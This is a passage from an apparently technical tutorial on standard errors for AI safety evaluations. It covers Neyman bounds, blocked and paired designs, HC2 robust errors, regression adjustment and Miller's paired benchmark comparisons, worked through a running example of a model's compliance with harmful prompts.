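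They reanalysed three experiments. The sharp bound cut the variance estimate most in a study in which 173 people watched one of two television comedies and then rated their warmth towards Arabs. The estimate fell by 15%, from 2.38 to 2.02, which shortens the confidence interval by about 8%. It fell by 12% in a study of hotel prices and by less than 2% in a trial of treatments for lung injury.

In the television study, adjusting for people's beforehand ratings had already reduced the variance estimate from 9.29 to 2.38. An evaluator with limited time should look for a good predictor of the outcome before trying to sharpen the bound.

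As a quick check, Mikhaeil and Green also suggest plotting the sorted errors of one group against those of the other. If the points lie on a straight line, the sharp bound is no better than Cauchy–Schwarz, and if the line also has a slope of 1, neither bound improves on the Neyman estimator. The gain is also small when the predictions are almost perfect.

### Randomising within categories of harm

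A sharper bound changes only the standard error that the evaluator reports. A different assignment scheme can reduce the true one.

Under simple random assignment, chance may put more of the cybercrime prompts in one group than in the other. If the model complies with those more readily, the imbalance shifts the estimate. The evaluator can prevent this by randomising separately within each category of harm, a scheme called stratified or blocked randomisation. If category k holds N_k prompts, the overall estimate and its variance are

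τ̂ = Σ (N_k/N) τ̂_k and Var(τ̂) = Σ (N_k/N)² Var(τ̂_k)

Each Var(τ̂_k) is Neyman's variance for that category alone, because the category is a small completely randomised experiment of its own.

Suppose the running example's pool has two categories of 200 prompts. In one, compliance falls from 50% to 23%, with 64 prompts improving and 10 getting worse. In the other it falls from 10% to 7%, with 16 improving and 10 getting worse. The totals are the same as before. If the evaluator sends 100 prompts from each category to each variant, the standard errors become:

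| | Simple random split | Split within categories |
|---|---|---|
| True standard error | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Sharp bound | 3.70 | 3.43 |
| Neyman estimator | 4.11 | 3.82 |

Aronow and colleagues note that their bound applies within each block if the blocks are large. With a dozen prompts per category, the sorted lists would be too short to rely on.

### Matched pairs of prompts

The smallest possible category has two prompts. The evaluator pairs similar prompts, such as two requests for the same dangerous recipe, and flips a coin for each pair to decide which prompt goes to which variant.

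Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, gives the variance for this design. Let J be the number of pairs, and let c_j1 and c_j2 be the averages of the two potential outcomes for the first and second prompt in pair j. Then

Var(τ̂) = (1/J²) Σ (c_j1 − c_j2)²

The more alike the two prompts are, the smaller the variance. But the evaluator can't estimate it within a pair. Each variant has only one score there, and a single score has no spread. The usual solution, due to Kosuke Imai, looks at the spread between pairs. If D_j is the intervention score minus the baseline score in pair j, then τ̂ is the mean of the D_j and

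V̂_pair = Σ (D_j − τ̂)² / [J(J − 1)]

On average, this estimate exceeds the true variance by Σ (τ_j − τ)²/[J(J − 1)], where τ_j is the average effect in pair j. The excess is zero if every pair has the same average effect.

Good pairs can make the excess very large. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 400 prompts form 200 pairs in which both prompts have the same two potential outcomes. Each pair then reveals both numbers on a ticket, as the same-prompt design does, so the coin flips make no difference to any D_j and the true standard error is zero. But V̂_pair gives a standard error of 3.38 points, entirely from differences in the effect between pairs. Those differences would matter to an evaluator interested in a wider population of prompts, but they are irrelevant to the uncertainty for the fixed pool.

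### Substituting and filling in outcomes

Imai's formula applies only to pairs. Chattopadhyay and Imbens look for general methods that give the Neyman estimator under complete randomisation and still work under other assignment schemes.

Their contrast approach uses data from one assignment to stand in for data from another. Take four prompts, with 1 paired with 3 and 2 paired with 4. The intervention group is then {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 4} or {2, 3}, with equal probability. The variance is the average squared error over these four assignments. If the effect is the same on every prompt, the squared error for {1, 2} is

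¼ [Y₁(0) + Y₂(0) − Y₃(0) − Y₄(0)]²

The evaluator can't observe all four baseline outcomes under any assignment. But prompts 1 and 4 have opposite signs in this expression, so adding the common effect τ to both leaves its value unchanged. The bracket then equals Y₁(1) + Y₂(0) − Y₃(0) − Y₄(1). The evaluator sees all four of these scores when the intervention group is {1, 4}. The group {2, 3} also works, and averaging over both keeps the estimate conservative when the effect varies.

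Chattopadhyay and Imbens prove that, with equal-sized groups and a pool size divisible by four, using every available substitute gives exactly the Neyman estimator under complete randomisation. Under matched pairs, it gives exactly V̂_pair.

The imputation approach fills in each prompt's missing outcome using a guessed effect β, which the evaluator adds to observed baseline scores and subtracts from observed intervention scores. A computer can then redraw the assignment thousands of times and measure how much the estimate varies. If each prompt has an even chance of either variant, the resulting variance estimate is conservative on average for any β chosen in advance. The variance then depends on each prompt only through the average of its two outcomes. The filled-in averages are correct on average, and because the variance is a convex function of them, their errors raise it on average.

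Using τ̂ as the guess makes the result slightly too small in some cases. Chattopadhyay and Imbens instead recommend calculating a separate guess for each prompt from all the other prompts. This is useful for assignment schemes with no convenient formula, such as redrawing the split until both groups have about the same average prompt length.

### Choosing a bound by optimisation

Neither approach involves searching for the tightest possible bound, and sorting doesn't help outside simple designs. Under complete randomisation, every set of n₁ prompts is equally likely to get the intervention, so the variance depends only on the two lists and their pairing, not on which prompt has which outcomes. With matched pairs, the variance also depends on which prompts are partners. Sorting loses that information because it moves outcomes from one prompt to another. Harshaw and colleagues conclude that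 the lists are not suitable summaries for complex designs or for experiments with interference.

The variance is a sum of products of potential outcomes, with weights that the design determines. Some of these products are unobservable. Y₁(1)Y₁(0) cannot be observed under any design, and neither can Y₁(1)Y₃(1) if prompts 1 and 3 are partners. A usable bound is the variance plus a quantity that cancels all the unobservable products and is never negative, whatever the outcomes are.

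Infinitely many bounds meet these conditions, and some are needlessly loose. Suppose one of two prompts is randomly assigned to the intervention variant and the other to the baseline variant. The model would comply with both prompts under the baseline and neither under the intervention. The estimate is −1 under either assignment, so its true variance is 0. One valid bound is the average squared estimate, which equals 1. A common method by Aronow and Samii gives 1.5, and in this two-prompt design its bound is never below the first, whatever the outcomes. Harshaw and colleagues call a bound inadmissible if another bound of the same type is never larger and sometimes smaller.

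An evaluator can use a computer to search for an admissible bound by minimising a measure of looseness. An evaluator who knows nothing about the outcomes in advance can choose between a bound that does well on average and one that limits the worst case. If pilot results are available, the evaluator can aim for a bound that is tight for outcomes like those in the pilot. A misleading pilot makes the bound looser than it could have been, but the bound is still valid. Using scores from the experiment itself to choose the bound could make it too small.

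Harshaw and colleagues compare only bounds that are weighted sums of products. Within that class, Neyman's bound is admissible for two equal groups under complete randomisation. The sorted bound, which improves on Neyman's, is outside the class. Harshaw and colleagues also warn that a tighter bound may be harder to estimate precisely, in which case a slightly looser one can be better.

### Which standard error to report

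The sharp bound is most useful with several hundred prompts, a simple random split and a large effect. The correction |τ̂|(1 − |τ̂|) peaks at an effect of 50 points. Ding and Dasgupta give an example with 40 units and success rates of 75% and 25%, where it cuts the variance estimate by 32%. But evaluators rarely need help to detect an effect that large. For an effect of 2 points in a pool of 400 prompts with compliance rates near 30%, the correction is about 2% of the variance, so it will rarely settle a doubtful case. It is therefore also of limited value in a search for small increases in harm, where an overly wide interval is most worrying.

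Generation noise is a more serious problem. The bound assumes that each prompt has a fixed outcome under each variant, and Aronow and colleagues point out that the variance is larger when the outcomes are random. Suppose every prompt has a 30% chance of compliance under the baseline and a 15% chance under the intervention, independently on each run. The standard error for the difference in those chances is then 4.11 points. The Neyman estimator gives the correct value, while the sharp bound still gives about 3.70, which is too small. The sharp bound is also too small if the prompts are a random sample from a very large population and the evaluator wants the average effect in that population.

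For most safety evaluations, the Neyman estimator is therefore the better standard error to report. The sharp bound is reasonable to add when tasks are expensive, the scores are reproducible and the claim concerns only the prompts in the pool. The evaluator should commit to it before seeing the scores, since using it only when the longer Neyman interval includes zero would produce more false alarms.

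## Why robust standard errors estimate Neyman's bound

Evaluators rarely calculate the Neyman estimator by hand. They usually fit a regression and copy the standard error from the output. In a split design, the simplest regression predicts each score from the assignment indicator Z_i (1 for the intervention variant, 0 for the baseline):

Y_i = α + βZ_i + e_i

Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard fitting method, chooses the α and β that minimise the sum of the squared errors e_i. Since Z_i has only two values, the regression makes one prediction per group, and the prediction that minimises a group's squared errors is its mean score. The estimate of α is therefore the baseline group's mean, and the estimate of β is the difference between the two means, τ̂. There are several ways to compute the standard error of this estimate, and one of the robust ones gives exactly the square root of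 the Neyman estimator.

### The sandwich formula

Let x_i be the column of numbers (1, Z_i), let X be the table with one such row per prompt, and let ê_i be prompt i's residual, which is its score minus its group's mean. The basic robust estimate of the variance is

V̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ ê_i² x_i x_iᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹

The two outer factors, the "bread", depend only on how many prompts are in each group. The "meat" between them contains the squared residuals. Their product is a two-by-two matrix whose bottom right entry is the variance of the estimated β.

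Another textbook by Ding, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), derives the formula from a model in which each score is a linear prediction plus an independent random error with its own variance σ_i². Under that model, the true variance is the same expression with σ_i² in place of ê_i². A single ê_i² is a poor estimate of σ_i², but the average in the meat is accurate when there are many observations. Friedhelm Eicker proposed the formula in 1967, and Halbert White popularised it in economics in 1980.

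With a single yes/no predictor, the matrices reduce to simple arithmetic. The estimate τ̂ is a weighted sum of the scores, with weight 1/n₁ on each intervention score and −1/n₀ on each baseline score. The sandwich formula squares each weight, multiplies it by the squared residual and adds up the results:

V̂ = (1/n₁²) Σ ê_i² (intervention group) + (1/n₀²) Σ ê_i² (baseline group)

By the definition of a sample variance, the squared residuals add up to (n₁ − 1)s₁² in the intervention group and (n₀ − 1)s₀² in the baseline group. So

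V̂ = [(n₁ − 1)/n₁] s₁²/n₁ + [(n₀ − 1)/n₀] s₀²/n₀

This is HC0, the oldest of the "heteroskedasticity-consistent" estimators (heteroskedasticity means unequal variances). It is slightly smaller than the Neyman estimator because each group's mean is calculated from the same scores as the residuals, which makes the residuals a little too small. *A Beta-Based Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator* (2026) notes that HC0 often underestimates the variance in small samples.

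### The HC2 identity

The later versions enlarge the residuals to compensate. HC2 and HC3 do this using each observation's leverage, h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i, which measures how much the observation's score moves its own prediction. In this regression the prediction is the group mean, and raising one score in the intervention group by 1 raises that group's mean by 1/n₁. Every prompt in the intervention group therefore has leverage 1/n₁, and every baseline prompt has leverage 1/n₀.

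HC2 divides each squared residual by 1 − h_i. For the intervention group this is (n₁ − 1)/n₁, which cancels the extra factor in HC0. The same happens in the baseline group, leaving

V̂_HC2 = s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀

That is the Neyman estimator. The usual reference for this result is *On equivalencies between design-based and regression-based variance estimators for randomized experiments* (Samii and Aronow, 2012). The result is algebraic, so it holds for every set of scores and any two group sizes above one.

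The table compares the four common versions. Its last two columns give typical standard errors in the running example, in percentage points. The first of these columns is for 200 prompts per variant, and the second is for 360 prompts on the intervention variant and 40 on the baseline.

| Version | Change to ê_i² | Factor on s₁²/n₁ | 200 and 200 | 360 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC0 | None | (n₁ − 1)/n₁ | 4.10 | 7.41 |
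| HC1 | Multiply by N/(N − 2) | N(n₁ − 1)/[(N − 2)n₁] | 4.11 | 7.43 |
| HC2 | Divide by 1 − h_i | 1 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| HC3 | Divide by (1 − h_i)² | n₁/(n₁ − 1) | 4.12 | 7.59 |

The factor on s₀²/n₀ is the same with n₀ in place of n₁. When the groups are equal in size, HC1 and HC2 are identical. HC3 is close to the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time. In this regression, ê_i/(1 − h_i) is the error from predicting a prompt's score with the mean of the other prompts in its group.

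With hundreds of prompts per group, the choice of HC version hardly matters. With five per group, the HC0 variance is 20% below the Neyman estimator and the HC3 variance is 25% above it. Software defaults differ, so evaluators should say which version they used. *Heteroskedasticity robust standard errors*, from Stata, explains that Stata's ordinary "robust" option gives HC1, and that HC2 and HC3 did better than HC1 in small samples when MacKinnon and White simulated them in 1985.

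*A First Course in Causal Inference* checks the identity on a job-training trial in which the trained group earned $1,794 more on average. Neyman's formula and HC2 both give a standard error of $670.9967. HC0 gives $669, while the default regression output, which assumes equal variances, gives $633.

### A different justification for the same number

The model behind the sandwich formula holds the assignment fixed and treats the errors as random, whereas in Neyman's model only the assignment is random. Freedman (2008) points out in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* that under Neyman's model, the responses have no variance once the assignment is known. If the evaluator repeated the study with the same assignment, every prompt would get the same score again, so every error variance σ_i² is zero.

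The residuals are nonzero because they measure how much outcomes differ among prompts in the same group. These differences make τ̂ change from one random assignment to the next. HC2 therefore estimates Neyman's upper bound on the variance, S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀, and is conservative because it does not subtract the effect-variation term.

This argument requires random assignment, but the software will compute HC2 for any table of scores, including one in which an engineer chose which prompts went through a new filter. In *Calculating standard errors for linear regression in randomized evaluations* (2020), the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences says it prefers HC2 for randomised trials because HC2 tends to reflect the variation from assigning a fixed set of units to different conditions. The office warns that HC2 may not suit other kinds of study.

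*Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (Ding, Li and Miratrix, 2017) shows that the same variance estimator is also justified when the units are treated as random draws instead of fixed, although the true variance differs. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the estimator's validity under both models as one reason why researchers rarely use the sharper bounds, which are valid under fewer models and take more work to compute.

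### Where the equal-variance formula fails

The default standard error in most regression software assumes that scores are equally variable in both groups. It pools all the residuals into one variance, σ̂² = Σ ê_i²/(N − 2), and then uses

V̂_classical = σ̂² N/(n₁n₀) ≈ s₁²/n₀ + s₀²/n₁

When both groups are large, the classical formula approximately divides each group's variance by the other group's size instead of its own. This error disappears when n₁ = n₀, and the formula then equals HC2 exactly. The error is also small when s₁² and s₀² are close.

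Neither condition holds if an evaluator sends 360 prompts to the intervention variant, perhaps to collect more examples of its failures, and only 40 to the baseline. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the 40 baseline prompts, whose scores vary more, but most of the residuals in the pooled variance come from the other group. The reverse split has the opposite problem:

| Intervention and baseline prompts | True standard error | Classical | Robust (HC2) |
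|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 3.35 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| 360 and 40 | 7.10 | 6.14 | 7.50 |
| 40 and 360 | 5.67 | 7.50 | 6.15 |

With 360 and 40 prompts, a nominal 95% interval from the classical formula would cover the true effect in only about 91% of assignments, if the normal approximation holds. The robust interval would cover it in about 96%. Imai (2021), in *Simple Linear Regression*, gives the average gap between the classical formula and S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ as

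(n₁ − n₀)(N − 1)(S₁² − S₀²)/[n₁n₀(N − 2)]

Imai adds that the gap persists in large samples. If the pool grows and the split stays at 90 to 10, the classical standard error remains too small by about the same percentage.

Samii and Aronow give the classical formula a design-based justification in one special case, showing that it matches the randomisation-based estimator when an intervention has the same effect on every unit. Such an effect leaves the spread of the scores unchanged, but it is rare with yes/no scores. The variance of such scores is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the compliance rate, so lowering a rate that is already below 50% also lowers the variance. The equal-variance assumption therefore tends to become less suitable as a safety intervention becomes more effective.

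### Adjusting for an older model's failures

Regression adjustment corrects for unlucky splits with a covariate (a measurement made before the assignment, such as each prompt's failure rate on an older model).

*Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data* (Lin, 2013) explains regression adjustment with a 1937 study that estimated the average area of a plant's leaves. Measuring a leaf's area took a long time but weighing it was quick, so the researcher weighed every leaf and measured the area of only a few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, their mean area is probably lower than the mean for all the leaves, and the researcher can use the relationship between weight and area to adjust the estimate upward.

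In a split design, the older model's failure rate X_i plays the part of the weight. The evaluator knows it for every prompt but sees the intervention outcome for only some of them. The adjusted mean for the intervention variant is

Ȳ₁ + q₁(X̄ − X̄₁)

where Ȳ₁ and X̄₁ are the intervention group's mean score and mean covariate, X̄ is the mean covariate in the whole pool, and q₁ is the slope from regressing scores on the covariate within that group. The baseline variant has its own adjusted mean with slope q₀, and the difference between the two adjusted means is the new estimate of τ.

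In the stratified example, suppose the older model complied with every prompt in the riskier 200-prompt category and refused every prompt in the other. Each slope is then the difference in compliance between the categories, about 0.40 for the baseline (50% against 10%) and 0.16 for the intervention (23% against 7%). If, by chance, 110 of the riskier prompts are in the intervention group and 90 are in the baseline group, the expected difference in compliance is −12.2 points, which understates the benefit. Adjustment lowers the intervention mean by 0.8 points and raises the baseline mean by 2 points, returning the difference to −15 points.

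Over all assignments, this gives a true standard error of about 3.05 points, roughly the same improvement in precision as randomising separately within the two categories. A covariate that predicts the scores better would help more, but it has to be something the intervention cannot affect, such as the older model's failure rate rather than the length of the new model's response.

### Freedman's objections

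The statistician David Freedman objected that random assignment does not justify the regression model. The usual adjusted regression adds X_i as a second predictor, with one slope for both groups, and assumes that the intervention has the same effect on every prompt. Freedman analysed this regression under Neyman's model, which lets the effect vary between prompts, and found three problems.

Adjustment can make the estimate less precise, and the loss can persist however large the pool is. The adjusted estimate is also biased, because the evaluator estimates the slope from the same randomly assigned scores that the slope is then used to correct. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

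The remaining objection is to the standard error that regression software reports by default. In one of Freedman's examples, a quarter of the subjects get treatment A, half get B and a quarter get C, and the researcher compares A with C. The true variance of the estimated difference is 6/N, but the software reports 8/N. If the outcomes under B become less variable, the true variance stays at 6/N but the reported one falls to 5/N. An evaluator who tests two filters and a baseline in one regression could report too small a standard error for the first filter's effect because outcomes under the second filter varied little.

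### Lin's reply

Lin accepts Freedman's framework and shows that two changes are enough in large samples. First, the evaluator regresses the score on Z_i, the centred covariate X_i − X̄, and their interaction Z_i(X_i − X̄), and takes the coefficient on Z_i as the estimate. The interaction gives each group its own slope, so this is the same method as in the leaf example. Second, the evaluator uses a robust standard error instead of the default one.

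Lin proves that in a large pool, the interacted estimate is at least as precise as the unadjusted one, even if the outcome is not linear in the covariate. The robust standard error is accurate or conservative with or without the interaction. With the interaction, the amount by which the robust variance estimate exceeds the true variance depends only on the variation in effects that the covariate does not predict.

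The single-slope regression errs because it weights the groups' slopes incorrectly. Both methods subtract a slope times the difference between the groups' mean covariates. The best slope is (n₀/N)q₁ + (n₁/N)q₀, which gives more weight to the smaller group's slope because that group's mean covariate tends to be further from the pool's. The single-slope regression instead uses roughly (n₁/N)q₁ + (n₀/N)q₀. With 200 prompts per variant, both slopes are 0.28 in the example. With 360 prompts on the intervention and 40 on the baseline, the best slope is 0.376, but the single-slope regression uses about 0.184 and so makes only about half the necessary correction.

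In other cases it corrects too much. *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* includes a deliberately difficult simulation with 1,000 subjects and 40,000 random assignments, in which the covariate predicts the treatment effect much better than it predicts the outcomes. These are the standard deviations of the estimates:

| Share of subjects given treatment A | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
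|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.142 |
| Single slope | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Separate slopes | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.099 |

The single slope nearly doubled the standard deviation when 75% of subjects got treatment A, but did not increase it when the split was even. Bias was small throughout. The largest was 0.006, in a case where the standard deviation was 0.099.

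An evaluator can avoid the bias by fixing the slope in advance. For example, subtracting the older model's score from the new score and comparing the average changes fixes the slope at 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that this estimate is always unbiased but is more precise than the unadjusted one only if the best slope is at least one half. In the running example, the best slope is 0.28, so subtracting the old scores would raise the true standard error from 3.35 to about 4.7 points. A slope from an earlier evaluation would also avoid the bias and would probably be closer to the best value.

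Lin still sees good reasons to report the unadjusted comparison first, because it is easier to understand and leaves no room to try several covariates and keep the most favorable result. Safety evaluators have many possible covariates, such as prompt length, category of harm and the scores of a dozen older models, so they should commit to an adjustment before seeing the new scores.

Lin's linear regression estimates the average effect τ even when the scores are 0 or 1. Logistic regression, a common choice for such outcomes, is not a direct substitute because its coefficient describes a ratio of odds rather than τ.

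### Recent work on finite samples

Most of Lin's guarantees hold only in the limit of a large pool. In a small pool, adjustment can do harm because the evaluator has to estimate the slopes as well as the means. Middleton's *Unifying Design-based Inference* (2021) proposes replacing a random part of the sandwich formula with its known average over assignments. One version of the resulting estimator is guaranteed to be conservative, and in simulations based on a real experiment it avoided the small-sample bias of the usual robust estimators.

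Song's *Design-Based Finite-Sample Analysis for Regression Adjustment* derives confidence intervals for adjusted estimates. The intervals are valid at any pool size, even with more covariates than units. Their exact widths depend on facts about the whole pool that an evaluator cannot observe, although Song outlines limits that the evaluator can compute from the data. The results are more useful for understanding when adjustment helps than for replacing standard software.

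Evaluators of language models can easily end up with too many covariates, because they can turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning. *Heteroskedasticity-Robust Inference in Linear Regression Models with Many Covariates* (2018) explains that the usual robust estimators are unreliable, even in large samples, unless the ratio of covariates to observations approaches zero as the sample grows. With 400 prompts, adjusting for one or two good predictors is safer than adjusting for a full embedding.

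### Conditions for a valid robust standard error in a split design

The evaluator must have assigned the prompts at random with known probabilities. Rambachan and Roth analyse what happens when the probabilities differ between units in an unknown way. The robust standard error remains conservative in large samples, but the estimate may be centred on the wrong value. Suppose each of the 120 prompts that break the baseline variant has a 60% chance of going to the intervention variant, and each of the other 280 has a 46% chance. The estimate would then average about −7 points instead of −15, and the standard error would not reflect this bias.

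One prompt's outcome must also not depend on which variants the other prompts went to, as the potential-outcome notation already assumes.

Each row in the regression should be one randomly assigned unit. If an evaluator runs each of the 400 prompts five times and enters 2,000 rows, the software treats them as 2,000 separate assignments. If the five runs always agree, the robust standard error falls from 4.11 to about 1.84 points without any new information. The evaluator should average the runs for each prompt before fitting the regression. If the evaluator assigns whole groups of prompts together, they should use cluster-robust standard errors.

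Both groups need enough prompts, and the size of the smaller group matters most. With few prompts, the HC2 estimate can be far off in a single assignment, and the normal approximation may fail. If the regression includes covariates, Lin advises making each group much larger than the number of covariates.

Finally, the fit should not depend mostly on a few prompts. Suppose an evaluator adjusts for prompt length, and 39 of the 40 baseline prompts have about 100 words while the last, a long jailbreak, has 5,000. This prompt's leverage is close to 1, so the baseline group's fitted line will pass almost exactly through the jailbreak's score. The residual is then close to zero, and HC0 includes almost no uncertainty from the prompt that largely determines the slope. HC2 and HC3 enlarge the residual, but the result is erratic because they multiply a tiny number by several hundred.

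Comparing HC0 with HC3 is a quick way to detect this problem, since the two differ only in how they use leverage. *Linear Model and Extensions* compares them in a regression of house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods. The HC3 standard error is about 19% larger than the HC0 standard error for the effect of the crime rate, but only about 5% larger for the effect of being next to the river. In a safety evaluation, a gap like the one for crime would be a reason to find the few prompts responsible and check whether the result survives without the covariate.

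## Prompts as a sample from a wider population

For a same-prompt design with deterministic outputs, Neyman's approach gives a standard error of zero. Researchers who treat the prompts as a sample think this answers the wrong question, because the developer wants to know how the intervention will affect user requests that aren't in the pool.

Wang gives a simple example of what goes wrong if the evaluator ignores the choice of questions. Two models answer the same 100 true/false questions, and each would give the same answers on every rerun. One is right on a random 50 and the other on a random 52. The second model is better on these questions, with no margin of error. But a model like this would typically score about 5 higher or lower on another set of 100 questions, so a gap of 2 is almost no evidence about which would do better on a new set.

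The same applies to a safety intervention that stops the model complying with 4 of 400 prompts and changes nothing else. It lowers the compliance rate on those 400 prompts by exactly 1 percentage point. On another 400 prompts of the same sort, it might stop the model complying with one, or with eight.

### Miller's standard error for a same-prompt difference

In 2024, Miller published the first full statement of this position for language models. Miller writes the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's expected score on that question and ε_i is generation noise with a mean of zero. Because Miller treats the questions as independent random draws, the average score is an ordinary sample mean.

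To compare two variants, the evaluator subtracts the baseline score from the intervention score on each prompt. If D_i is that difference and D̄ is its mean over the N prompts, the standard error of D̄ is

SE = √{ Σ (D_i − D̄)² / [N(N − 1)] }

When outputs are deterministic, D_i is the effect Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), and the expression under the root is S_τ²/N. This is the effect-variation term from Neyman's variance, which the evaluator can now calculate. In the running example, the standard error is √(0.2281/400), or 2.39 points, and the 95% interval is −19.7 to −10.3.

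Regression software gives the same figure if the evaluator regresses the differences D_i on a constant and requests HC2, because every prompt then has leverage 1/N and the sandwich formula reduces to S_τ²/N. A common mistake is to enter all 800 scores as separate rows and regress them on the variant. HC2 then gives √[(S₁² + S₀²)/400], or 2.91 points, because the software treats the two columns of scores as coming from different prompts.

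The two results differ because the models' scores covary. Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/N, where A and B are the two models. The variance falls whenever the models tend to score low on the same questions, which Miller expects even of unrelated models. It falls by about a third in the running example.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ:

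N = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the expected difference between the two models, σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' average generation noise, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the first factor is about 7.85. With no generation noise, ω² is S_τ². If effects vary as much as they do in the running example, 400 prompts are enough to detect a difference of 6.7 points, and detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 1,990.

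In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so Miller recommends that new evaluations have at least 1,000. The 1/9 seems to be a mistake, because the example assumes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the paired formula then gives 1/12, or about 730 questions. But the running example shows that a safety evaluation with yes/no scores can need far more than 1,000.

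Lowering the temperature does not reliably reduce the number of questions an evaluation needs. Miller considers a true/false evaluation in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but at temperature zero, averaging repeated answers no longer reduces it.

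### Extensions to several models

Later work mostly extended or applied these formulas. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits a single statistical model to all the scores, with a fixed effect for each language model and a random effect for each question. This method reproduces Miller's paired test exactly when there are two language models, and it also works with more than two.

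That matters to an evaluator who tests several interventions at once. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of 2,000 simulations. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction) cut that to 4%. On real answers from six small open models to 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 did afterwards. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements Miller's methods, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard were not significant after correction.

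Many evaluators still report margins of error that are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Why the effect-variation term cancels in a split design

In a split design, treating the prompts as a sample adds a second stage of chance. First the N prompts come from a very large population, and then the evaluator randomly assigns them to variants. Ding and colleagues separate the two stages with the law of total variance:

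Var(τ̂) = E[Var(τ̂ | pool)] + Var(τ)

The first part is Neyman's variance, averaged over all the pools that the evaluator might have drawn. Let V₁, V₀ and V_τ be the population variances of the two outcomes and of the effect. The pool's S₁², S₀² and S_τ² equal these on average, so the first part is V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀ − V_τ/N. The second part is the variance of the pool's own average effect τ. As the mean of N independent draws, τ has variance V_τ/N. Adding the two gives

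Var(τ̂) = V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀

The effect-variation term is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. If effects vary widely between prompts, the split estimate stays closer to the pool's average effect, but that average varies more from pool to pool, and the two changes in variance cancel. In the running example, the squares of 3.35 and 2.39 add up to the square of 4.11, the standard error that the Neyman estimator typically gives.

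The Neyman and HC2 estimators are therefore unbiased for the wider-population variance, so an evaluator with a split design can use the same standard error for the fixed set of prompts and the wider population.

Ding and colleagues also argue from the infinite population to the fixed pool. They subtract V_τ/N from the infinite-population formula, which gives Neyman's variance as an average over pools. They then prove that the formula holds for every individual pool. Any gap between it and the true variance would be a quadratic function of the outcomes that averages zero for every possible population, and only a function that is always zero does that. A statistician can therefore assume an infinite population for convenience and still get a conservative formula for the fixed pool. Ding and colleagues recommend this as a method of proof, but grant that the sampling assumption is "typically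 untenable".

### A sample from a finite list

Sometimes the wider population is a real list. A developer might keep 2,000 vetted requests and run a random 400 of them to save money. Abadie and colleagues derive the variance for this intermediate case. Let L be the length of the list, and let S₁², S₀² and S_τ² now describe the whole list. The variance in a split design is

S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_τ²/L

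With L = N this is Neyman's variance, and as L grows the last term vanishes. For a same-prompt design, only the part due to sampling remains:

(S_τ²/N)(1 − N/L)

The second factor is a finite-population correction. It shrinks the variance because the evaluator has already seen the fraction N/L of the list. If the scores on the list vary as they do in the running example, a random 400 prompts gives these true standard errors, in percentage points:

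| Length of the list | Split design | Same-prompt design |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.35 | 0 |
| 800 | 3.75 | 1.69 |
| 2,000 | 3.97 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited | 4.11 | 2.39 |

The correction is easy to apply in a same-prompt design, where the evaluator can estimate S_τ² from the differences. If the sample is less than a tenth of the list, the correction makes little difference, shortening the interval by about 5% at most.

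*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents a method that improves on simple random sampling from a list. The method picks each question with a known probability, which depends on the model's earlier answers and is higher for more informative questions, then corrects the estimate for the unequal probabilities. On two benchmark suites, it needed as little as a fifth of the questions that uniform sampling needed for an interval of the same width.

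According to Abadie and colleagues, random assignment makes an estimate valid for the units in the sample, and random sampling allows the researcher to extend it to the population. A same-prompt evaluation has no random assignment, so any claim about other prompts depends entirely on how the prompts in the pool were selected.

### Wang's measurements of question and generation noise

Miller's formulas separate the variance between questions from generation noise but don't show which is larger in practice. Wang measured both, using millions of scored answers from public evaluations, mostly of coding, mathematics and reasoning. The study compares every pair of models on the same questions, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For models A and B and question x, it splits the variance of the difference into two parts:

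Var(A − B) = Var_x(E[A − B | x]) + E_x(Var[A − B | x])

The first part comes from the choice of questions and the second from generation noise. Separating them takes several answers per question. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. With K answers per question, the variance of the question averages includes 1/K of the generation noise, so Wang subtracts that amount. In a test with five answers per question, skipping the subtraction made the estimate of question noise wrong by about 70%.

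HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much the choice of method matters. For two models that solve about half the problems, Wang gives these figures in percentage points:

| Analysis | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
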